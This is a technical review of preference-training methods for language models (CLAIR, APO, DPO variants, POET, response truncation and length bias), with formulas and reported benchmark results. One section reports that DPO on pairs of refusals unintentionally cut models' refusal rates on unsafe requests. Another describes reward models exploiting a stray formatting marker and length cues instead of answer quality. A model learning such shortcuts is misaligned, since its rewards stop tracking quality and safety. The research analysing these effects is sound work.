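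One such difference is that GPT-4 Turbo wrote the whole chosen response in the control but only part of it in CLAIR. The shared text in CLAIR's pairs therefore also makes it harder to tell the chosen response from the rejected one by who wrote it. For CLAIR, GPT-4 Turbo also reasoned about each answer's faults before revising it, which may have made the revisions better than the answers it wrote from scratch. The control therefore can't show how much of CLAIR's advantage comes from making the mistakes easier to identify.

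CLAIR does much worse against the judged Llama answers. It wins with APO-zero on both test versions and loses the other six comparisons. The two datasets also have more similar degrees of overlap between paired responses than one might expect. Jaccard similarity ignores word order, so it doesn't distinguish copied sentences from shared vocabulary, but a measure that accounts for order gives a similar result. Turning one response into the other takes an average of 1,108 single-character edits for CLAIR, which is hardly a minimal revision, and 1,258 for the judged answers.

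On the length-corrected version of AlpacaEval 2, the best result for the judged answers is a gain of 7.63 points, compared with 5.08 for CLAIR. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues prefer MixEval-Hard because its questions have known answers, and they argue that the length correction becomes unreliable when a model almost always writes more than the baseline. This could explain a surprisingly high score for imitating the control's answers, which lengthened responses by 1,883 characters. The objection is weaker for the comparison between judged answers and CLAIR, because responses grew by 386 characters in the judged run and 520 in the CLAIR run. With DPO, CLAIR lengthened responses by 966 characters, more than either of the other datasets in the table.

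The gain of 7.65 points, which closes 45% of the gap to GPT-4 Turbo, is also less reliable than it sounds because it comes from the best of 18 checkpoints, picked by their scores on the same test. The average gain over the checkpoints was 2.93 points. About 40 of the 76 additional correct answers came from TriviaQA, a general-knowledge quiz, while the score on MMLU, a collection of exam questions, fell by nearly five points. In August, CLAIR's lead over the judged answers was only 0.6 points.

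### Anchoring each response (APO)

DPO asks only that the chosen response gain on the rejected one. Anchored Preference Optimization, or APO, also specifies which way each response's probability should move. APO-zero is meant for chosen responses that are better than what the model usually writes:

$$\mathcal L_{\text{APO-zero}}=-\sigma(\hat r_w)+\sigma(\hat r_l)$$

Here $\hat r_w$ and $\hat r_l$ are the implicit rewards of the chosen and rejected responses. For chosen responses that are worse than the model's usual writing, APO-down lowers both probabilities and lowers the rejected one more:

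$$\mathcal L_{\text{APO-down}}=\sigma(\hat r_w)-\sigma(\hat r_w-\hat r_l)$$

CLAIR's revisions should be better than Llama's own answers, and as the theory predicts, APO-down lowered the scores on both test versions.

The gradient of APO-zero shows how it differs from DPO:

$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal L_{\text{APO-zero}}=-\beta\big[\delta(\hat r_w)\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\delta(\hat r_l)\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\big],\qquad \delta(z)=\sigma(z)\big(1-\sigma(z)\big)$$

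At the start of training both rewards are zero and both factors are 1/4, so the first step goes in the same direction as DPO's, at half the strength. Later steps differ because DPO always pushes equally hard on both responses, while APO-zero pushes less on a response the further its reward has moved from zero. If the chosen reward is +0.5 and the rejected reward is −2, the factors are 0.24 and 0.10. The upward push on the chosen response is then more than twice as strong as the downward push on the rejected one, so an opening that both responses share gets a net upward push, whereas under DPO the two pushes on it would cancel.

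On 100 held-out pairs, DPO's rewards rose at first, as with APO-zero, and then fell, as with APO-down. This suggests that likelihood displacement explains some of DPO's poor June result on CLAIR. Likelihood displacement can't fully explain why the control failed, because rewards followed very similar paths on CLAIR and on the control, while the test scores were far apart.

An experiment in the paper's appendix gives some unexpected support for the value of overlap. The researchers split each pair into two separate training examples, one to encourage and one to discourage. APO-zero's loss is a sum over the two responses, so splitting them should change which texts share an update but not the overall objective. Yet CLAIR's best June gain fell from 7.65 to 1.40 points, and its August gain from 5.95 to 3.20. The gains for the judged Llama answers barely changed (4.65 to 4.35 in June and 5.35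 to 5.60 in August). A likely reason is that copied passages cancel only when both responses are in the same update, which matters much more for revisions than for independent answers. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues don't draw this conclusion, which rests on a few training runs.

### How the chosen response loses probability

The chosen response can become less likely because one set of parameters produces both responses. Write $g_w$ and $g_l$ for the gradients of their log-probabilities. *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment* derives the approximate effect of one small DPO step:

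$$\Delta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)\approx C\big(\|g_w\|^2-\langle g_w,g_l\rangle\big),\qquad \Delta\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\approx C\big(\langle g_w,g_l\rangle-\|g_l\|^2\big)$$

The positive constant $C$ combines the step size with DPO's common factor. The inner product $\langle g_w,g_l\rangle$ is large when the gradients are long and point in similar directions. In that case, raising one response's probability also raises the other's. If $\|g_w\|^2$ is 4, $\|g_l\|^2$ is 9 and the inner product is 5, the chosen log-probability changes by $-C$ and the rejected one by $-4C$. The margin grows, as DPO requires, but both responses become less likely.

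Shared tokens tend to make the inner product larger. When two responses are nearly identical, $\|g_w\|^2-\langle g_w,g_l\rangle$ is a small difference between two large numbers and can easily be negative. Its sign then depends on which gradient is longer.

In CLAIR, the revision starts out less probable than the original answer, so its gradient is probably larger and both probabilities can rise. As training makes the rejected wording less probable, the gradient of that wording grows, until both probabilities fall. This would fit the rise and fall that D'Oosterlinck and colleagues saw, but they did not measure the gradients.

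### From "No" to "Yes"

Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) showed in *Unintentional Unalignment* that displacement can happen with a single prompt and one-token answers. They used DPO to train models to prefer one response to a statement over another. When OLMo-1B learned to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, and "Yes" was among the tokens that gained most. When Llama-3-8B learned to prefer "Sure" to "Yes", the probability of "Sure" fell from 0.98 to 0.39, while "No" and "Never" rose. Razin and colleagues call displacement catastrophic when the lost probability goes to much worse answers, as in these cases, and benign when it goes to equally good ones, such as the same word in lower case.

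A model computes each token's logit as the inner product of that token's vector and the hidden representation of the text so far. Training the model to prefer "No" to "Never" therefore moves the hidden representation in the direction of the vector for "No" minus the vector for "Never".

As an invented example, suppose the first entry of each token's vector stands for negation and the second for everyday conversation. Let "No" be (2, 1), "Never" (3, 0) and "Yes" (−2, 1). The difference between "No" and "Never" is (−1, 1), which points away from negation because "Never" is the more negative word. A step in this direction changes the logits of "No", "Never" and "Yes" by −1, −3 and +3 respectively. The margin between "No" and "Never" widens as intended, but "Yes" gains the most. Training also adjusts the token vectors themselves, which helps "No", but in the experiments this wasn't enough to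 prevent the fall.

For longer responses, the hidden representations at every position matter too. Let $H_w$ be the sum of the hidden representations from which the model predicts each token of the chosen response, and $H_l$ the same sum for the rejected one. Razin and colleagues define the centered hidden embedding similarity, or CHES, as

$$\mathrm{CHES}=\langle H_w,H_l\rangle-\|H_w\|^2=\langle H_w,\,H_l-H_w\rangle$$

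A higher score predicts a larger fall in the chosen response's probability. The score comes from a simplified analysis that treats hidden representations as freely adjustable and sets many coefficients, most of them positive in practice, to one.

The researchers tested the prediction by ranking UltraFeedback's pairs by CHES score and training models on groups of 512 pairs from different parts of the ranking. Chosen responses always lost more probability in groups with higher scores, but in the lowest-scoring groups they became more likely.

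Two responses can share most of their text and still have a low CHES score. The second form of the formula shows that two identical responses score exactly zero. A high score requires the rejected response's sum to extend further than the chosen one's in the same direction, which often happens when the rejected response is longer. If GPT-4 Turbo's revisions tend to lengthen Llama's answers, CLAIR's pairs could have fairly low scores despite their overlap. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues did not compute these scores.

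### Training a model to refuse, and getting compliance

Razin and colleagues also tested the effect on safety training, one of the few places where this evidence goes beyond mathematics, code and general chat. For each unsafe request, they sampled two answers from a model and labelled refusals as better than compliance. The models already refused most requests, so both answers were refusals for more than 70% of them. In those cases, the researchers used a reward model to choose the better answer.

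DPO on these pairs lowered Llama-3-8B-Instruct's refusal rate on the training prompts from 74.4% to 33.4%, and Gemma-2B-IT's from 80.5% to 54.8%. The rates dropped similarly on new prompts. This happened even though no pair ranked compliance above refusal. As with "No" and "Never", training the model to separate two similar answers moved probability to answers with the opposite meaning.

Keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores prevented the drop and raised refusal rates. Adding an imitation term for the chosen responses also prevented the drop but raised refusal rates less. Pairs of two refusals and pairs of two compliant answers both tended to have high scores, and training on either kind alone lowered refusal rates.

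These were independent samples, not revisions, but CLAIR could easily produce similar pairs. If an editor lightly improves a refusal, perhaps by making it more polite, both responses are still refusals. A developer who wants fewer harmful answers would probably do better to have the editor turn a compliant answer into a refusal, even though the two responses would then share far less text.

### Edit distance and DPO-Positive

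In *Smaug* (2024), Pal, Karkhanis and colleagues had earlier blamed a simpler kind of similarity. According to *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*, they saw chosen responses lose probability under DPO when the edit distance within each pair was small. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) notes that several papers blame similar responses but measure similarity differently. The choice of measure matters, because edit distance did not predict displacement when Razin and colleagues sorted UltraFeedback by it.

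Both findings could be right, because UltraFeedback contains few very close pairs. Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging and Modeling Correlations in Pairwise Data for Direct Preference Optimization*, found that even in the closest sixth of its pairs, the average edit distance is 0.57 on a scale where 0 means identical. Edit distance might matter little in that range but a great deal when two responses differ by one word.

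The remedy in *Smaug*, DPO-Positive, penalises any fall of the chosen response below its starting probability. Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking DPO*, write its loss as

$$\mathcal L=-\log\sigma\big(\hat r_w-\hat r_l-\lambda\max(0,-\hat r_w)\big)$$

If the chosen reward is −0.5 and the rejected reward is −2, the DPO margin is 1.5. With $\lambda=5$, the penalty is 2.5, which lowers the margin to −1 and raises the loss from 0.20 to 1.31. While the chosen response is below its starting probability, its gradient also gets six times the weight of the rejected one's. In a hybrid pair, the gradients on the shared opening therefore no longer cancel, so the model learns to imitate that opening.

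Cho and colleagues object that DPO-Positive can still reduce its loss indefinitely by pushing the probability of the rejected response towards zero. Their method, BDPO, limits how far the loss can fall this way. They compared the methods on ordinary preference pairs, with one run per setting. On an instruction-following test, a Qwen model with half a billion parameters scored 25.3 after DPO, 26.5 after DPO-Positive and 27.2 after BDPO. For a 7-billion-parameter model the scores were 72.7, 72.5 and 74.3, so DPO-Positive gave no benefit at the larger size.

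### Newer remedies and their costs

*DPO-Shift*, by Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), multiplies the rejected reward by a number $f$ slightly below 1, which weakens the downward push on the rejected response. The researchers prove that when the gradients for the chosen and rejected responses point in similar directions, a step of this method leaves the chosen response more likely than a step of DPO would. This condition held for 71% of the UltraFeedback pairs they checked. The margin between the two responses is usually smaller than with DPO.

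With $f=0.95$, a trained Llama 3-8B assigned much higher probability to held-out chosen responses than the DPO model did. Its perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing between at each step, was 4.5 instead of 19.0. But preventing displacement evidently doesn't guarantee better answers, since the model scored 6.44 on the chat test MT-Bench, slightly below DPO's 6.51. Other values of $f$ did better, up to 6.74, with no clear pattern.

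In *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026), Pipano, Sabach and colleagues trace the problem to the drift penalty behind DPO. If a response's probability changes by a factor of $t$, the penalty depends on $t\log t$, which is smallest at $t=1/e$, or about 0.37. The loss is computed only on the responses in the training pairs, and, taken alone, those responses incur a smaller penalty if their probability falls to 37% of its original value than if it stays the same. The researchers replace $t\log t$ with $\tfrac12(\log t)^2$, which is smallest at $t=1$. In the resulting loss, SquaredPO, the implicit reward becomes $\beta(\log t)/t$.

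They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to summarise Reddit posts, and GPT-4 compared the trained model's summaries with the original model's. DPO's win rate was 51.8% after one pass through the data, 45.0% after two and 34.7% after four. SquaredPO's stayed between 50.6% and 51.0%. Chosen responses still lost probability under SquaredPO, but much less than under DPO.

The stability is real, but a win rate of 51% also means that the model had hardly improved on its starting point. One possible reason is that training on a pair has practically stopped by the time the rejected response's log-ratio reaches −7. At the paper's $\beta$ of 0.01, that response then contributes about 77 to SquaredPO's margin, compared with 0.07 under DPO. After one pass, the two methods scored almost the same on general chat tests.

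Some reports of displacement also describe a milder problem. *ACPO* (2026) proposes a similar asymmetric remedy for image models. It reports that DPO's chosen reward rose early in training and then dropped to about +2. Because the reward was still positive, no displacement had occurred overall by Razin and colleagues' definition.

Another option is to change the loss only for difficult pairs. Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*, found that DPO worked worse on pairs whose two responses had similar quality ratings, but that imitating the chosen responses from those pairs helped. This advice may not carry over to revisions, which can be close to the original in wording but far from it in quality, as when an editor corrects a single fatal mistake. Imitating CLAIR's revisions gained at most 2.7 points in August, about half of what either DPO or APO-zero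 gained from the same pairs.

### Editing the losing answer toward the winning one (DPO-BMC)

Jiang and colleagues start from existing preference pairs. They have GPT-4 edit only the undesirable parts of the losing response, using the winning one as a guide. The edited version becomes the chosen response, and the original losing response remains the rejected one. Unlike CLAIR's reviser, this editor has a better answer to copy from and is asked only to fix what is wrong, not to make the text more engaging.

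Their method, DPO-BMC, also gives extra weight to tokens that differ between the two responses. If the model currently gives such a token probability $p$, its weight in the loss is

$$1+\min\left(\frac1p,\ \delta\right)$$

and all other tokens have weight 1. The cap $\delta$ worked best at about 3, so differing tokens count between two and four times as much as shared ones. DPO already pushes harder on unlikely tokens, and this adds to the effect. A differing token with 10% probability now gets about 17 times the push of one with 90%, up from nine times. That helps if the token is a correction the model hasn't learned, but it equally amplifies any unusual wording that GPT-4 brings in.

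The experiments separate the effect of the edited data from that of the weighted loss. The table gives average accuracy on question answering and mathematics for Llama-2-7B, and the length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2 for Llama-3-8B, all in percent.

| Training | Questions | Mathematics | Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 59.0 | 47.6 | 7.5 |
| DPO, ordinary pairs | 61.3 | 48.3 | 16.0 |
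| DPO, pairs with a shared opening | 60.9 | 47.8 | 15.2 |
| DPO, edited pairs | 63.4 | 49.1 | 20.6 |
| Weighted loss, ordinary pairs | 62.5 | 48.8 | 17.7 |
| Weighted loss, edited pairs | 65.1 | 49.6 | 22.4 |

Plain DPO benefits from the edited pairs in all three columns, so light revision doesn't always need a special loss, although CLAIR's June results might suggest it does. But overlap alone doesn't help. To make pairs with a shared opening, the researchers had the model continue from the start of the winning response and used the result as the losing one. Training on these pairs worked slightly worse than training on ordinary ones, perhaps because nothing ensured that the continuation contained a mistake.

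The direction of editing also mattered. When GPT-4 made the winning response worse instead of improving the losing one, the chat score under the weighted loss fell from 22.4 to 18.9. Jiang and colleagues suggest that language models are poor at imitating the subtle errors in real losing answers. The invisible fairies in SeaPO are a more extreme example of this problem.

The chat gains depend partly on the length correction. DPO on edited pairs produced responses about a quarter shorter than DPO on ordinary pairs did, and its win rate without the correction was slightly lower (14.4% against 14.8%). DPO on CLAIR's revisions made responses longer. The two projects used different models and prompts, but the contrast suggests that the editor's instructions can influence a trained model's style as much as the decision to edit does.

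Jiang and colleagues also sorted UltraFeedback's pairs by edit distance, split them into six equal groups, and trained on each group separately. Plain DPO did worst on the closest pairs, scoring 7.7% on the chat test, and best on a middle group, at 10.5%. Editing the closest pairs reduced their average distance from 0.57 to 0.45, and training on the edited pairs raised the score to 10.8%. The content of the remaining differences therefore seems to matter more than their number.

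The researchers compared implicit rewards on held-out UltraFeedback pairs to see whether the method assigns credit better. DPO-BMC had an average margin of 0.74 and gave the chosen response the higher reward in 73.60% of pairs, compared with 0.54 and 72.19% for DPO. Ranking accuracy therefore rose by only 1.4 percentage points, and the larger margin is weak evidence because heavier weights on some tokens can enlarge it without improving the ranking.

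They also show token rewards for one question, which asks for the first number when 5, 13, 99, 1 and 22 are arranged in descending order. DPO gives most tokens similar rewards, but gives lower ones to some wrong tokens, such as "13". DPO-BMC gives higher rewards to important words like "descending order" and penalises the errors more clearly. This single example has the same limits as the heat maps for Step-Controlled DPO. The two models also differ in both training data and loss, so the example can't show which of these caused the difference in rewards.

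In the rejected responses, the first token of each passage that GPT-4 had changed usually had a low probability, and the tokens after it had higher ones. Jiang and colleagues take this to mean that the model recognises the start of an undesirable passage. The pattern could also reflect ordinary uncertainty about wording. A changed passage starts where the text could have gone another way, and at such places the probability is often spread over several options, even when all of them are correct. Measuring the same probabilities where GPT-4 had replaced one good phrase with another would help to separate the two explanations.

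## Cutting responses short

Unlike revising a response, cutting it short requires no judgment of quality, only a choice of what share of the text to keep. In *Shallow Preference Signals*, Qi, Qiu and colleagues (2025) cut both responses in existing preference pairs and kept the original labels. If a chosen response was better because of its last paragraph, the cut removed the reason for its label. Training on the cut pairs barely reduced the models' performance, and the researchers concluded that what makes one response better than another often shows in its early tokens.

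### Training on the first half

Qi and colleagues trained reward models on three datasets of mostly machine-written responses and on SHP, where people wrote both the responses and the labels. They tested the models on RewardBench, which has about 3,000 pairs of responses, by counting how often a model gave the better response the higher score. Guessing would score 50%. The table shows the total score in percent for each share of the text kept.

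| Training data | All | 50% | 40% | 33% | 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork | 75.85 | 75.88 | 76.35 | 70.00 | 69.92 |
| UltraFeedback | 73.91 | 73.27 | 71.94 | 70.18 | 63.55 |
| RLHFlow | 65.96 | 72.16 | 69.71 | 62.44 | 55.62 |
| SHP | 70.08 | 70.56 | 69.89 | 68.82 | 67.12 |

The half-point gain from keeping 40% of the Skywork text is too small to mean much, since a score near 75% on 3,000 pairs has a standard error of about 0.8 points. But it is surprising that removing 60% of the text barely changed the score. The researchers included SHP, which is human-written, to check whether the effect came from language models writing one token at a time. It evidently doesn't, because SHP held up best of all when they kept only a quarter of the text.

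DPO gave similar results. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct started with a length-controlled win rate of 21.45% on AlpacaEval 2. Training on the full Skywork pairs raised it to 24.90%, and training on the first halves raised it to 25.19%. Training on the first 40% and 33% of the text gave 24.85% and 23.51%, and training on the first quarter left it at 21.13%, slightly below where it started. AlpacaEval 2 has only 805 prompts, too few to tell whether the full text was better or worse than the first half or even the first third.

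### What the totals hide

RewardBench has four categories, and the Skywork reward models changed in opposite directions on two of them.

| Skywork text kept | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 80.7 | 70.4 | 82.2 | 70.4 |
| 50% | 73.2 | 71.1 | 80.7 | 77.7 |
| 40% | 70.4 | 69.7 | 79.5 | 81.0 |
| 33% | 58.7 | 67.8 | 81.6 | 70.6 |
| 25% | 59.8 | 67.3 | 80.3 | 74.5 |

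The model trained on 40% of the text got about 37 more of the 358 chat pairs wrong than the model trained on the full text. A gain of more than ten points in reasoning hides this serious loss in the total score. The ranking of the totals also depends on how the four category scores are combined, which the paper doesn't explain. A plain average gives 75.9% for the full Skywork text and 75.2% for 40% of it, so the shorter text no longer wins. On UltraFeedback, a plain average also reverses the published order, but there it favours the shorter text (72.4% against 71.1%).

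The RLHFlow improvement likewise comes entirely from reasoning, which rose from 59.8% to 83.7% when the researchers kept half of each response. The other three categories moved by less than three points. Reasoning scores did not improve with UltraFeedback or SHP.

The improvement in reasoning is surprising. Cutting a worked solution to 40% of its length usually removes the final answer, so training on such fragments would seem likely to make a reward model worse at telling right solutions from wrong ones. Perhaps something in the full text interfered with learning this distinction.

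### A stray marker in the Skywork data

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) reported in *RM-R1* that in one subset of the Skywork dataset, every rejected response contained a formatting marker that opens a turn of conversation, while no chosen response did. The rejected responses also tended to span several turns, while the chosen ones usually had one. This subset makes up about 30% of the data and consists mainly of mathematics and code. A reward model can label all of it correctly by detecting the marker. Chen and colleagues left the subset out of their training data.

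Cutting the responses may have improved reasoning by removing the marker and forcing the reward model to look at the solutions. A model that relied on the marker would learn little mathematics from these pairs, and would do poorly on RewardBench's reasoning questions if the marker is absent there. This would also explain why chat, which gets little from this subset, did not improve.

A cut removes the marker only if the marker comes after the cut point. If the extra turns double the length of a rejected response, the first marker comes about halfway through, and a cut at 40% removes it. If they quadruple the length, the first marker comes about a quarter of the way through and remains after the same cut. The reasoning scores also don't fully fit the conjecture, because they fell back to 70.6% when only the first third of the text was kept, which should have removed even more markers. Nobody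 has reported the marker in the RLHFlow data, where reasoning improved most. Deleting the marker and the extra turns from the Skywork pairs and repeating the experiment would be a simple way to test the conjecture.

### Predicting the label and finding the fault

Even in clean data, early text can predict a label without containing the fault. For example, one solution to an algebra problem might begin by defining its variables, while another starts multiplying numbers straight away. A reward model may learn to favour the careful opening because it is a sign of a good solution, but the careless solution could be correct until a slip in its last line.

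The Skywork data offers several such signs. *Skywork-Reward* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) describes safety pairs in which refusals are the chosen responses to harmful prompts and the rejected responses to harmless ones, so the first few words are often enough to predict the label. This probably explains why the safety score barely fell even with only a quarter of the text. Other parts of the data mix responses from several language models, and a response's opening may reveal which model wrote it.

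Qi and colleagues also trained separate reward models on UltraFeedback for helpfulness, honesty, instruction following and truthfulness. Average test accuracy was 88% with full responses and 70.5% with only the first tenth of each response. The first tenth rarely contains the decisive mistake, so much of that accuracy must come from indirect signs.

If two hybrid responses share the first 40% of their text, cutting both at that point leaves two identical texts with one labeled as better, so the early text can't predict the label. The findings on Skywork and UltraFeedback concern mostly independent responses, which differ from the start, so they give no reason to put the edit in a hybrid response near the beginning.

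Another of Qi and colleagues' arguments rests on where DPO changes a model. At each position $t$, they measured the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between a DPO-trained model and its reference model:

$$\mathrm{KL}_t=\sum_{v} p_t(v)\,\log\frac{p_t(v)}{q_t(v)}$$

Here $p_t(v)$ and $q_t(v)$ are the probabilities that the trained model and the reference model give to token $v$ at that position. The sum is the average log-ratio of these probabilities when the next token is sampled from the trained model. The divergence was high at the start of responses and fell as they went on. But the models also have more room to differ at the start, where many words are possible. Later, the preceding text often makes one next word nearly certain under both models, so the divergence has to be small. The model in this test had also trained on full responses, so the measurement can't show what training on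 cut ones does.

A decoding experiment comes closer to a causal test. The researchers had the DPO model write only the first tokens of a response and the reference model write the rest. For the same total KL divergence, a reward model scored these responses higher than ones produced by blending the two models at every token. A good opening evidently helps the reference model continue well.

Xiao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Bridging the Reward-Generation Gap in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, tested the value of openings more directly. They cut 1,000 UltraFeedback pairs at various points, had language models finish both responses, and scored the results with a reward model. The expected quality of an opening $y_{\le k}$ is

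$$Q(y_{\le k})=\mathbb E_{y_{>k}}\big[r(x,\,y_{\le k}\oplus y_{>k})\big]$$

where $\oplus$ joins the opening to a new continuation. The gap in $Q$ between chosen and rejected responses appeared early and then grew ever more slowly. This is much better evidence than a correct prediction, because it measures what an opening leads to, as Setlur and colleagues did for steps in mathematics. It suggests that early choices really do decide much of the quality of ordinary chat answers, at least as a reward model sees it. Xiao and colleagues don't expect the same in mathematics, where everything may depend on the final answer.

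*Masking Frequent Tokens Sharpens Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) divides responses by how common their tokens are, rather than by position. With the most frequent tokens removed, a reward model's ranking of what remained agreed with human labels in 61.4% of pairs, more than when it was given only the frequent ones.

Qi and colleagues warn against taking their result as advice. They call training on cut responses "shallow alignment", which may improve benchmark scores while leaving a model further from what people value. The worry seems right to me for faults that come late in a response.

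Training a model on only the first three paragraphs of a report doesn't directly discourage deception that appears in the tenth, though none of these experiments examined deception.

### How length gets into a sum

Cutting could also leave the label easy to predict from length. Qi and colleagues give formulas that cut both responses at the same position, but they describe their datasets as keeping a percentage of the original token length, which implies that each response was cut in proportion to its own length. If 40% is kept, a chosen response of 300 tokens and a rejected one of 200 become 120 and 80, so the chosen one is still 50% longer.

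DPO can learn this cue because its implicit reward adds up one term per token. Suppose, with invented figures, that training raises the average token's log-ratio by 0.01 in both responses. The 300-token response gains 3 and the 200-token response gains 2, so the margin grows by 1 although the model has learned nothing about which response is better. After the cut, the gains are 1.2 and 0.8, so the margin still grows, but only by 0.4. One way for the model to raise all these terms is to become less likely to stop, since it could have ended the response at each token that continues it.

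*Data Selection for LLM Alignment Using Fine-Grained Preferences* (2025) cites a 2023 study by Singhal and colleagues among the evidence that reward models favour longer responses regardless of quality. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) recounts a 2024 finding by Park and colleagues that DPO's implicit reward correlated only weakly with length on the kind of data used for training, but substantially on responses that the trained model wrote itself. Checking the training pairs can therefore miss this bias.

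The labels also affect response length. In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025), a model trained on GPT-4o's preference labels wrote responses about 200 characters longer than those of a model trained on labels that marked the larger model's answer as better.

### Equal shares and equal lengths

Xiao and colleagues compared two ways of shortening responses, a comparison missing from Qi and colleagues' experiments. Their method, POET, cuts the longer response in each pair to the length of the shorter one. The alternative cuts each response to a share of its own length. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2 for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model. SimPO is a relative of DPO that scores a response by its average log-probability per token and needs no reference model.

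| Share kept | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, share of own length | 14.1 | 17.2 | 16.2 | 12.9 |
| DPO, equal lengths first | 23.5 | 24.9 | 26.7 | 24.7 |
| SimPO, share of own length | 12.5 | 17.0 | 11.9 | 20.0 |
| SimPO, equal lengths first | 19.9 | 26.1 | 24.5 | 24.2 |

Under DPO, shortening alone gained at most 4.3 points, while making the lengths equal gained 11.8. Most of POET's gain seems achievable without special emphasis on openings, although Xiao and colleagues credit the improvement mainly to that emphasis. Their own comparison with two other methods suggests that length matters more. SamPO computes the reward from a random subset of tokens, which breaks the reward's link with length without favouring openings, and it reached 22.4%. D²PO gives each token less weight than the one before, so tokens after the 200th hardly count, and it reached only 15.1%.

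Length can't be the whole explanation, because SimPO already divides by length and still gained 4.2 points from POET. SamPO gave it no benefit.

The gains were also smaller on stronger models trained on their own responses. POET raised DPO's length-controlled win rate from 65.9% to 70.4% on a Llama model and from 78.4% to 79.7% on a Gemma model. But both models wrote shorter answers, and their win rates without length control fell by about four or five points.

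Keeping the old label is safe only if the cut responses would still rank the same way when finished. In three settings, a reward model's scores matched the ranking for 91.4% to 98.5% of pairs. Small differences in this figure may matter a lot. In a separate test with SimPO, POET lowered the win rate by 2.8 points where 93.8% of rankings held and raised it by 2.0 points where 98.5% held. However, the quality gap between responses was also larger in the second case.

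After training on pairs that favoured the safer response, the Mistral model responded safely to 45.2% of 500 harmful requests with DPO and 82.1% with POET. A model usually refuses or complies in its first sentence, so a method that keeps the openings of responses should do best on this kind of test. The test contained no harmless requests, so a model that refused everything would have scored 100%.

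### A missing ending

POET removes the ending of only one response, including its end marker. If the chosen response is the longer one, it loses its end marker while the rejected response keeps its marker. DPO then lowers the marker's probability in the rejected response without raising it in the chosen one, which might teach a model to write more. Under SimPO, POET lengthened the Mistral model's answers from 1,777 to 1,939 characters, but under DPO it shortened them, perhaps because removing the larger length cue mattered more. Xiao and colleagues did not test the end marker's effect separately.

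The cue is much stronger when someone pairs a complete answer with its own first half. Suppose the complete answer is the chosen response and the cut comes after token $k$. The shared opening cancels, and the DPO margin becomes

$$\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_{>k}\mid x,y_{\le k})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_{>k}\mid x,y_{\le k})}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(\text{end}\mid x,y_{\le k})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\text{end}\mid x,y_{\le k})}$$

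The model can increase this margin by making the second half more likely or by making the answer less likely to stop at $k$. It can do either without learning what was good about the second half. If the developer leaves the end marker off the cut response, the second term disappears and training on the pair only teaches the model to imitate the second half. With the labels reversed and no marker, the loss pushes down the probability of the second half without pushing up the probability of anything else.

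A separate reward model can pick up the cue even more directly, because its score usually comes from the hidden representation at the last token, as *Probing Preference Representations* (2025) describes. That representation is likely to differ between a finished sentence and one that is cut off partway, regardless of the quality of the earlier text.

The *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) describes a reinforcement learning run in which a model first learned to finish its responses within a length limit. The 7-billion-parameter model trained on mathematics with a limit of about 8,000 tokens, and at first some 40% of its responses hit that limit. Overall accuracy rose during the first 100 steps, but accuracy on the responses that finished fell sharply. The early gains must therefore have come from finishing more often, and the finished answers improved only later. The run did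 not use preference pairs, but a preference label that depends on whether a response is complete could have a similar effect.

### Correcting for length

A common correction gives length its own term in the reward. *Data Selection for LLM Alignment Using Fine-Grained Preferences* splits the reward into a quality score $r_q$ and a length score $\rho\,|y|$, where $|y|$ is the length of the response. In the Bradley–Terry loss this gives

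$$-\log\sigma\big(r_q(x,y_w)-r_q(x,y_l)+\rho(|y_w|-|y_l|)\big)$$

Suppose $\rho$ is 0.01 and the two quality scores start out equal. If the chosen response is 100 tokens longer, the length term is 1, and the push on the quality scores is only about half as strong as it would be without the correction, because length already predicts the label. If the chosen response is 100 tokens shorter, the push is nearly 50% stronger than it would be without the correction.

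Recent measurements suggest that such corrections often don't work as intended. *BA-DPO* (2026) reports that R-DPO, a version of DPO with a length penalty, removed 77% to 89% of the extra length that DPO had added, but the trained models then preferred the shorter response, reversing the bias. SamPO made responses longer than DPO did, although it had made them shorter on Xiao and colleagues' Mistral model. On the larger of the two models in *BA-DPO*, the judge's scores ranked the methods in order of response length, so it is hard to tell whether any correction improved the answers.

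Reward models have the same problem. *One Bias After Another* (2026) measured rank correlations between length and reward of 0.27 to 0.47 in four cases, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. After a correction, all four correlations rose, to between 0.31 and 0.50, though only one increase was statistically significant. Some correlation is legitimate, since a longer answer can be better because it explains more.

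Hybrid responses make it harder to choose a length correction, because the length difference may be the edit itself. When an annotator deletes an invented cat from a description, the chosen response is shorter because the false claim is gone. A penalty designed for chat data, where longer responses usually win, would strengthen this pair's push toward shorter responses and could make a model that already says too little say even less. Cutting the responses to equal length can fail altogether if the false claim was the last sentence of the description, because the cut removes it from the rejected response and the two texts then differ only in whether an end marker follows.

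## Traces that editing leaves in a response

A difference in length is easy to measure, but editing can also leave traces that nobody thinks to check for. A language model asked to correct one date may also fix typos and tidy the paragraphs. If this happens to every chosen response, tidiness predicts the label as well as accuracy does, and a model trained on the pairs can learn to favor either.

### Rewriting twice

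*RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2025) measures how much a reward model's score depends on one attribute of a response, such as its length or sentiment. It has a language model change only that attribute to see how far the score moves. This is better than comparing the average scores of responses with and without the attribute, which may differ in other ways too. Longer responses might also contain fewer mistakes, for example. But the method works only if the rewriter changes nothing else, and GPT-4o, the rewriter in these experiments, nearly always fixed typos whatever its instructions.

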